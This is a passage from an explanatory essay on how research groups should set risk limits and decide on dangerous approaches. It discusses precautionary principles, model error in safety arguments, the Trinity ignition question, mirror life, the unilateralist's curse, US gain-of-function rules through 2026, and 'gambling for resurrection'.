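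The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects to strong precautionary rules because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, approving a new drug may harm patients, but so may withholding it. His own version, the anti-catastrophe principle, applies when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. Under this principle, regulators should take special measures against the worst outcome, while considering what those measures cost and any dangers they create.

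The philosopher Daniel Steel treats precaution as a rule with three adjustable parts: how serious the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows. He adds two conditions. The rule must be consistent, so a version that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. It must also be efficient, which means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the first condition.

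The twelve are a hard case for all three versions because they still face a 52% chance of catastrophe without F. Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no benefit can outweigh. But if the original catastrophe is also ruin, the group's expected loss is infinite whether or not it tries F, so comparing expected losses doesn't help it choose. The sensible fix is to pick the option with the lower chance of ruin, which is the same comparison that produced the 2.1% limit.

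If an accident with F would be no worse than the original catastrophe, both options have the same worst outcome, so Sunstein's principle gives little guidance. But if failure would kill many people and an accident would kill everyone, a rule based only on the worst outcome would forbid F however small its risk, even for a group that was almost certain to fail without it. Sunstein considers the dangers of precaution in order to prevent this result, but doing so requires the group to weigh one danger against the other.

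Steel's consistency condition does better. If F's accident risk is 5%, trying it would lower the group's chance of success by about 2.5 percentage points, while banning it would lower that chance by about one point. A rule against anything that reduces the chance by more than two points therefore forbids F and allows the ban. If F's accident risk is 1%, trying it lowers the chance by only half a point, so any rule strict enough to forbid F also forbids banning it. The dividing line is again an accident risk of about 2.1%. With reliable numbers, consistent precaution gives the same answer here as expected value.

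So the objection succeeds against rules based only on the danger of acting, but it is much weaker when doing nothing is safe, as it was at Brookhaven. In those cases it seems reasonable to make the people who propose an experiment prove their case.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

All three kinds of limit rely on somebody's argument about the risk, and that argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the chance people need to know is:

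P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility of a flaw adds ten in a million, so the total risk is about eleven in a million. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would only lower the total to about ten in a million. Looking for flaws in the argument would be far more useful.

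A one in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. One of the arguments for the Brookhaven collider had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because we could only have observed a world that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year.

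The formula's weak point is the risk if the argument is flawed, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. If that risk is 0.1% in the first example, the total is two in a million, and if it is 10%, the total is about 100 in a million. A reasonable estimate is whatever you would have believed before hearing the argument, but people will disagree about that too. Ord and colleagues admit the difficulty. In an illustration for the Large Hadron Collider, they allow at most 1,000 deaths on average and assume a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The risk if it is flawed must then be below 0.15%, and they think nobody had given a good enough reason to believe the risk was that low.

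Critics reply that this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since no argument that pencils are safe is infallible. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. Hiller and Hasan give much the same answer about Pascal's mugger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for taking less likely dangers seriously when the stakes are higher, faces a similar objection and answers it partly by considering who raises the concern.

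Model error is a serious problem for very low ceilings. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) explains that the chance of such a number being wrong is much larger than the number itself. If a safety argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the overall risk can meet Kent's ceiling of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the risk would be below 10⁻¹² even with a flawed argument.

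It matters for the twelve as well. Suppose the volunteer has a careful argument that F's accident risk is 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance she has missed something, in which case the risk is 20%. The overall risk is then about 2.1%, which cancels almost all the benefit of trying F.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In the original example, an independent argument of the same quality would reduce the total risk from eleven in a million to about one in a million. If the second argument fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, the total risk is two in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

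### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The designers of the atomic bomb faced such a risk during the war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In Compton's later account, as Nautilus retells it, Oppenheimer also worried about hydrogen in the oceans.

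Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin answered this in a report known as LA-602. A fire of this kind can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They chose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and still calculated that the losses would always be larger. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that reaching those temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, so the people who approved that test relied on earlier calculations.

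According to Kent, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in a 1959 interview with Compton that he would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe were greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also reportedly said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. He evidently thought an accident would be much worse than losing the war, so his limit should have been far below the break-even point for two equally bad outcomes.

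There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Kent found no basis in LA-602 for calculating a probability. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical physicists, about the figure. Bethe thought Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure and regarded a risk of that size as just about acceptable.

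Bethe (1946) had already published a separate explanation of why the air could not catch fire. An atomic bomb heats its surroundings to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years. Bethe called this argument only supplementary, because the temperatures inside stars also come from theory. He added that every improved bomb would need a new check before its first test. When another physicist revived the fear in 1975, Bethe wrote that there was "no chance whatever" of such a fire, as Horgan recalls in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

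Bethe was right about the atmosphere. But in 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield between four and eight megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. So even excellent physicists, working carefully on a question they know to be dangerous, sometimes get the answer badly wrong.

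### Forbid the subject or the step?

If the project had banned all work on igniting the atmosphere, nobody could have written LA-602. Research on a dangerous subject usually starts with theory and simulation, continues with contained experiments, and ends with release into the world. The early steps are often harmless in themselves, and they help people find out whether the later ones are dangerous. This is a strong reason to restrict particular steps rather than ban whole subjects.

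A ban on a whole subject is easier to understand and harder to evade than a ban on only its dangerous experiments. People who have spent five years on theory and simulations will also want to run the experiments. The group should therefore count a step's indirect risk as well as its direct one. Suppose a simulation can't hurt anybody, but publishing it raises the chance that someone will run a certain experiment from 5% to 10%, and the experiment has a 2% accident risk. Publishing the simulation then adds a 0.1% risk of an accident. That may be worth accepting if the result also shows people how to avoid the accident.

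Theory is most dangerous when it gives readers a method they couldn't easily have worked out themselves, especially if the method takes few resources to use. But warning that an approach is dangerous, without explaining how to carry it out, may discourage careful researchers more than it helps reckless ones. *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the danger it describes is avoidable only if everyone knows about it. A rule that allows all theory is therefore too loose, but total secrecy would keep warnings from the people who need them.

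The line between a contained experiment and a release also depends on what could escape. A group can often shut down a machine that goes wrong. But if an organism can multiply, a single containment failure may amount to a release, so the limit has to apply before anyone makes the organism.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed components. Chemists can already make mirror-image versions of some of these molecules, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

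In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. The 38 authors included researchers who had hoped to create them. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, and mirror versions of those bacteria could do the same. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

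Their limit applies to specific steps toward mirror bacteria. They would not permit research that aims to create the bacteria, and they ask funders to say they won't support it. They would also prohibit making a mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, since either would bring a living mirror cell much closer. They recommend no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins and nucleic acids, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Most research on building ordinary cells from non-living parts could continue, and so could studies of how mirror molecules affect the immune system.

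Even a carefully contained experiment with mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Scientists could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and laboratories have accidents. Once a safe version existed, other people could remove the safeguards fairly easily. RAND's strategy, as summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, makes the same point more bluntly. Containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so waiting to see how the technology develops offers little protection.

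All three forms of limit support this ban, and the case is much easier than the one facing the twelve. If creating a mirror bacterium had only a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would still be 8,000 deaths, and Adamala and colleagues say that people can get the likely benefits in other ways. One in a million is also far above Kent's ceiling. A precautionary limit wouldn't rule out inaction here, because the world loses little by going without mirror bacteria.

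The danger is uncertain, since nobody has observed a mirror bacterium infecting anything. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British government advisers noted that mirror-image molecules might help a bacterium avoid immune defences but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Adamala and colleagues would lift the ban if there were compelling evidence that mirror bacteria are safe. Experiments with individual mirror molecules could provide some evidence, but probably never enough to prove that a whole organism is harmless, so the ban might be permanent even if the bacteria would be harmless. This would be a serious objection if mirror bacteria offered a large benefit that nothing else could.

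A more worrying objection is that the permitted work also brings mirror life closer. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that once scientists can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, they could use the same method with mirror parts. But stopping all of that work would mean losing much useful biology. As a compromise, they propose restricting the last few steps, considering whether to monitor orders for mirror DNA and RNA components, and reviewing the rules as the science changes.

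By October 2026 the discussion had spread well beyond the original group, but mirror life still didn't exist. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned about it that year, and that specialists met at a conference in Singapore on September 28. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), published on July 31, presents a plan to stop anyone from creating it and treats cooperation with China as essential. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Newsbeast's *Τι είναι η «καθρεφτική ζωή»* describes a first proposal for detecting mirror organisms, from the universities of Strathclyde and Durham. The method uses fluorescent dyes, and its inventors plan to test it on harmless ordinary organisms.

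In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. Money may not be much of an obstacle. Their co-author James Smith told 80,000 Hours that people put the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion, which many governments and some companies could afford. If scientists learn to build ordinary cells sooner than expected, a ban that starts at a complete mirror genome may start too late, and regulators would have to extend it to earlier work that they now allow.

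## Who should decide whether a dangerous approach may be tried?

Somebody has to apply a danger limit. If the twelve researchers leave the decision about F to the volunteer who wants to try it, they are relying on the person most likely to have underestimated the risk. The problem is worse if several groups could each try F without asking the others.

### The most optimistic group decides

Suppose five groups could each carry out the same harmful approach. All five want what is best for everyone, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging the approach safe. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five hold back, and a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten groups, the second figure rises to 89%.

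This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The groups don't have to be selfish or reckless, and their estimates can be right on average. Because any one group can start the approach, the highest estimate of its value determines whether it is tried.

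In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each group's estimate equals the true value of the approach plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each group has a 16% chance of thinking it is positive and going ahead. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is then about 50% with four groups and 58% with five. If the true value is −3, that chance is below 1% even with five groups. The curse therefore matters most when errors are large compared with the harm.

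One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but Austin was the one who imported a dozen or two from England, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Trying every approach makes the curse worse because it adds both groups and approaches. If the five groups each consider three harmful approaches, they have 15 opportunities to make the mistake, and the chance that at least one harmful approach goes ahead rises to 96%. Even a well-chosen danger limit gives little protection if each group decides alone whether an approach exceeds it.

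### Sharing evidence and holding back

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias towards action.

Groups that disagree about whether to try a dangerous approach can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may show the optimistic group what it has missed. But the groups may not know about each other, and people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree. Sharing can also be the dangerous act itself. If scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, for example, they couldn't send everyone the details to help decide whether to publish, because that would spread the information they might need to withhold.

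A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Careful bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would suggest they had overestimated it. A research group can similarly ask whether it would still go ahead if every other group had decided against it. Suppose an approach is equally likely to be useful or harmful, and each of five groups independently judges it correctly 80% of the time. A group that judges it useful should be 80% confident. But if the others act on their own judgements, the group's decision makes a difference only when all four have judged the approach harmful, and in that case its confidence should be only 1.5%.

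Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious groups should be in a version of their model where good and bad approaches are equally common. A group on its own should act whenever its estimate of an approach's value is above zero. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Real groups rarely have such precise estimates or know how many other groups there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation.

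### Who gets a vote?

Their simplest remedy is for groups to keep forming their own opinions but defer to others on whether to act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, though nobody is likely to adopt it. More realistically, groups could follow existing laws and customs or hold a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could imagine how the vote would go and act on the result.

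Suppose again that each of the five groups judges an approach correctly 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The rule they use makes a large difference:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful approach goes ahead | Chance that a useful approach goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may go ahead | 67% | 99.97% |
| One chosen group decides | 20% | 80% |
| At least three of five must agree | 6% | 94% |
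| At least four of five must agree | 0.7% | 74% |
| All five must agree | 0.03% | 33% |

The last row shows the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. If any group can block an approach, the most pessimistic group decides, and two-thirds of useful approaches never start. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. The veto held by each permanent member of the UN Security Council can have the same effect.

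A majority vote does well in both columns, but the best rule depends on how much harm a bad approach could do. If useful and harmful approaches are equally common, a simple majority is best only when a harmful approach does less than four times as much damage as a useful one does good. From four to 64 times, four of the five should have to agree, and above 64 times, all five should. If F's accident risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the possible loss is about seven times the possible gain, so the twelve should require four votes out of five.

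These figures hold only if the groups make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty safety argument, a vote gives no more protection than asking one of them.

It is also unclear who should get a vote. A vote among the groups able to carry out an approach leaves out the people it might kill. It also leaves out groups that never learned how to carry out the approach because they thought it was a bad idea, which tilts the result towards going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group might fairly lose its vote if it intends to ignore the result.

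They also describe a case in which scientists did hold back together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. It helped that the researchers could identify each other and that a delay of some months did them fairly little harm.

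### Has acting alone mostly done good?

The most obvious objection is that many people we now admire ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty to friends and the difficulty of doing anything new already discourage people from acting alone. Anyone who wants to stop a project should therefore give evidence of a specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule.

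Some of these examples fit the curse badly. Tubman helped people escape from slavery and Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis, so their opponents were hardly making honest mistakes about the common good. Commenters on the essay make a similar point and add that newer technologies can do damage that is harder to reverse. But the objection still applies to scientific research, where a majority can honestly believe that a good idea is dangerous.

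In their 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might have gone worse if everyone had conformed. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that a wider electorate might have supported him, and they suspect that people remember successful rebels better than failed ones.

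*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version circulated as a working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), acknowledged more openly that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. It suggested that acting alone might have worked out well because people were too deferential and the curse offset that bias, or because humanity was lucky with one long bet on science. If it was luck, people should adopt the principle now, but if they are still too deferential, adopting it could make things worse. The paper also warned that better coordination could help groups that ought to fail, such as a cartel of mafia bosses.

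Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if a computer model predicts side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. A new company will probably fail, but society gains when many people try to start one. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and rare disasters.

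That division seems sensible, and it lets the twelve treat their approaches differently. Anyone should be free to start work on a safe approach, since a mistake only wastes effort, but starting work on F should require other people's agreement. Armstrong's own example of a rare disaster is one caused by research that makes influenza more dangerous. He says scientists in that field relied on reviews designed for ordinary research.

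### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" experiments say they help people recognise dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics fear that an accident or a deliberate release could start a pandemic. The US government has changed its rules several times since:

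| Rule | What it covered | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | New federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air | The White House, with some exemptions by the funding agency |
| Review framework, December 2017 | Work funded by the health department and expected to involve enhanced pathogens that would probably be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | The funding agency, after review by a departmental committee |
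| Policy of May 2024 | Federally funded work on a wider range of agents, with the strictest review for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | The funding agency, after checks by the research institution and, for the strictest category, a federal department |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, suspended until a new policy was ready | The president, with agencies identifying the projects |
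| Policy of July 2026 | Federally funded work on any biological agent that could produce one of seven dangerous outcomes | Banned if it meets the definition; doubtful cases go to a single review body before the agency decides |

The 2014 pause stopped 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Virologists complained that it also stopped useful work, such as research on MERS, and the NIH later exempted ten of the projects.

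The 2017 framework ended the pause, but NIH both funded most of the research and decided which proposals to send for review. Critics complained that it sent very few and that the review committee worked in secret. The framework also covered only pathogens with high fatality rates. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that NIH's advisory board proposed extending review to other pathogens because Covid-19 had caused a global disaster despite its low fatality rate.

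The 2024 policy pleased people on both sides more than the earlier rules had. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the research under review (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist, thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports much tighter limits, later called it weak in *Headwinds and harm* (2026).

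The 2024 policy was never tested, because President Trump signed the executive order the day before the policy was due to take effect. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its vague wording could stop fairly safe and useful studies. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

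### The rules in late 2026

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026). It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. The first category includes creating mirror organisms. Purely computational work is generally exempt.

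If an experiment only might produce one of these outcomes, a new review body must first check that it falls outside the ban. The body should normally report within 90 days, or within 30 for urgent cases such as a declared health emergency. Using a single body for all agencies makes it harder for researchers to seek out the most lenient reviewer. Its independence is limited, though, because the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials.

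Researchers still make the first judgement about their own work. If someone wrongly declares an experiment harmless, the funding agency may notice, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of such declarations each year. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The threat of this penalty encourages people to be careful, and perhaps to avoid useful research near the boundary.

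The policy sets no numerical limit on risk. It defines a "potential" outcome as one that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, which summarises a report in *Science*, quotes Lipsitch as saying the results could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, that the government should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease.

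In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson strongly supports the policy. When two scientists defended gain-of-function research that August, he asked for a single example in which the dangerous kind had helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. His question is reasonable, because most research on pathogens doesn't involve making them more dangerous. But few of the dangerous experiments have been done, so a lack of past benefits is only modest evidence against future ones.

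Several layers of review can also block good work. Suppose the institution, the review body and the funding agency make their decisions independently, and each wrongly rejects 20% of useful proposals. Only 51% of useful proposals would get through all three. If each also wrongly approved 20% of harmful proposals, fewer than 1% of those would get through. This trade-off may be justified for experiments that could start a pandemic, but probably not for most research on tuberculosis. A researcher whose proposal is blocked should at least be able to find out why and try again with a safer design.

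By early October 2026, the new system was not yet fully in place. The review body was due by October 18. One part of the policy sets a mid-November deadline for agency guidance, while another allows until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both the guidance and the review body are ready. NIH is separately consulting on a draft biosafety policy (2026) that would replace its guidelines on recombinant DNA, first issued nearly 50 years ago, with rules for all biohazards.

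The new policy also leaves a large gap. Under it, the government can withhold federal money, but it acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such research in the United States. Institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report dangerous projects that others fund, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar rules. If a ban stopped three of the five groups in the original example, there would still be a 36% chance that at least one of the other two went ahead.

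A law covering every American laboratory would not bind other countries. As long as countries' rules differ, the country most optimistic about a dangerous experiment will be the one most likely to allow it. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) call for governments to bring their rules closer together, and note that many countries still lack the structures to oversee this work.

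## Does a desperate situation justify riskier approaches?

A group that has run out of safe ideas will eventually point out to reviewers of dangerous research that the limit on F depends on W, the chance of a good outcome without F. An accident can only ruin an outcome that would otherwise have been good, so the lower W is, the less harm an accident can do.

Suppose again that F has a 2% chance of success if everything else fails. When W was 48%, the highest acceptable accident risk was 2.1%. Under the same condition, it rises to 27.5% when W is 5%. When W is zero, any risk short of certainty is acceptable, because even a tiny chance of success is better than none.

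The reasoning is valid, and in some cases it is plainly right. A patient who is certain to die tonight can sensibly take an untested drug that will probably kill her, because she knows that nothing else will save her and the drug can't leave her worse off or hurt anyone else. A research group can rarely be sure that its other options will fail, or that a risky approach won't make the situation worse or harm other people.

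### How sure is the group that W is low?

Suppose the group thinks W is 5% and F's accident risk is 20%. If it is right about W, trying F raises the chance of a good outcome from 5% to 5.5%. If W is really 48%, trying F lowers that chance from 48% to 39%. Because the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain, the group should not try F if it thinks there is more than a 6% chance that W is 48%.

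A group that is unsure about W should use its average estimate, which can be much higher than the most likely value. For example, if it sees a 90% chance that W is 1% and a 10% chance that W is 50%, its average estimate is 5.9%. Its limit on accident risk is then 24%, compared with 66% if it used only the most likely value.

W also includes approaches that nobody has thought of yet, which pessimists can easily leave out. Suppose none of the known approaches can work, but each year there is a 3% chance that somebody finds a new one, which would have a 50% chance of working in time. Over ten years, that makes W about 13% and the limit about 12%, even though nobody currently knows what to do.

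The group might also be wrong about F, since people who have given up on everything else are probably not the best judges of the one idea they have left. If F's chance of success is 0.2% instead of 2%, the limit at a W of 5% falls from 27.5% to 3.7%.

### Is there really nothing left to lose?

The argument from desperation also assumes that an accident would be no worse than the catastrophe already coming. The table compares this assumption with a case in which the drop from failure to an accident is as large as the drop from success to failure.

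| Chance of a good outcome without F (W) | Limit if an accident is as bad as failure | Limit if an accident is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 7.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 66% | 1.9% |
| 0% | Anything below 100% | 2.0% |

In the last column, losing all hope raises the limit only from 0.7% to 2%. The extra harm from an accident stays the same however bad the alternative is, so a desperate group still has a lot to lose.

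An accident can be worse because it comes sooner. Suppose the catastrophe is ten years away, and preventing it would give people another 50 years on average. An accident this year would also take away the ten years they were going to have anyway. The limit is then 9%, even if W is zero.

It might also hurt people who were never in danger. If the catastrophe threatens one country and an accident would spread to its neighbours, the neighbours gain nothing when F works, so for them no accident risk is acceptable. Counting the lives in all the countries might still favour F, but the threatened country is a poor judge of that on its own, and its neighbours would have good reason to want a say.

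### Gambling for resurrection

For decades, economists have called excessive risk-taking by troubled banks "gambling for resurrection," as Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz noted in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (2019).

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it closes today, the shareholders get nothing. It could instead make an investment with a 20% chance of raising its assets to $120 million and an 80% chance of reducing them to $70 million. The investment loses $10 million on average, but it gives the shareholders a 20% chance of keeping $20 million, so they gain $4 million on average. The average loss to the depositors, or whoever insures them, rises from $10 million to $24 million.

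Political leaders can face a similar temptation. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models a leader who cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of at least half of a group of powerful people. Each of them is more likely to support her if a war goes well. Suppose the group has 200 members and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the model, she has an 8% chance of keeping her job. If she switches to a strategy that is equally likely to end at 0.2 or 0.6, the average outcome for her country is the same, but her chance of staying in office rises to 46%. A leader who is already winning has an incentive to avoid risk.

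Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the First World War. By the end of 1916, its leaders were desperate for a peace good enough to keep them in power. They launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war, which it did. An earlier model in Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994) relied on leaders knowing more than the public. Goemans and Fey show that leaders can have a reason to gamble even when everyone has the same information, so openness alone may not stop them.

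People with an incentive to gamble don't necessarily do so. In *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?*, Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2020) studied American banks from 1985 to 1994 and from 2005 to 2014. They counted a bank as distressed if it was in the worst tenth on two measures of financial strength. Outside a crisis, distressed banks typically raised their capital by about 0.8% of their assets over the next year. They also cut dividends, shrank their balance sheets and made less risky loans. Even the banks that later failed had usually been cutting back.

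Ben-David and colleagues add that some banks may still have gambled, and that the average bank might have cut its risks further if it hadn't been tempted to gamble. They could also measure only the risks that showed up in the data. They attribute the banks' behaviour to several restraints, including regulation and managers' own interests. This evidence is therefore a reason to keep those restraints on a desperate group, but it doesn't support assuming that every desperate group is reckless.

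The twelve researchers seem to have less of this problem, because a catastrophe would hit all of them. But suppose one of them has spent five years on an approach that has just failed, and F is her last chance to rescue her career. Her own prospects may be close to zero while the group's are 48%, and she could confuse the two without meaning to. The group could ask people with no connection to F to estimate W before they hear about her proposal. It could also promise her a good job if F doesn't go ahead.

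### Unlikely approaches that can't hurt anyone

A harmless approach passes the danger limit whatever W is, so the group only has to compare it with other uses of the effort. Pessimism can change the result of that comparison. Suppose that after years of poor results, the twelve decide that A's ceiling is 1%, not 50%. With k at 0.25, the twelfth person on A adds about 0.014 percentage points to the chance of success. As the first person on an untried approach with a ceiling of 0.5%, she would add 0.11 points, about eight times as much, although its ceiling is half as high as A's.

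*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* makes a similar complaint about pessimists in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It imagines someone who is over 99% sure her own approach will fail but still recommends that everyone keep working on it and ignore the alternatives. The post argues that, at some level of pessimism, she should look at those alternatives, such as an international agreement to build only specialised AI systems.

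One commenter replied that the pessimists had considered the alternatives and thought them even less likely to work. This is a fair answer, since a 1% chance is better than a 0.1% chance, but it is hard to be so sure about approaches that few people have tried. The post's author wanted to see the reasons. The complaint was aimed mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which eventually changed direction. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) expected to prioritize policy and communications over research.

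### Playing to your outs

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out which cards would let her win, known as her "outs", and to prepare for drawing one. Suppose she has one turn left and two of the 40 cards in her deck would save her, giving her a 5% chance of drawing an out. Because a narrow defeat is worth no more than a heavy one, she should make the move that wins if she draws an out, even if it leads to a heavier defeat if she doesn't.

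Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, advises people who think humanity will probably not survive advanced AI to plan for the cases in which it still can, without pretending that those cases are likely.

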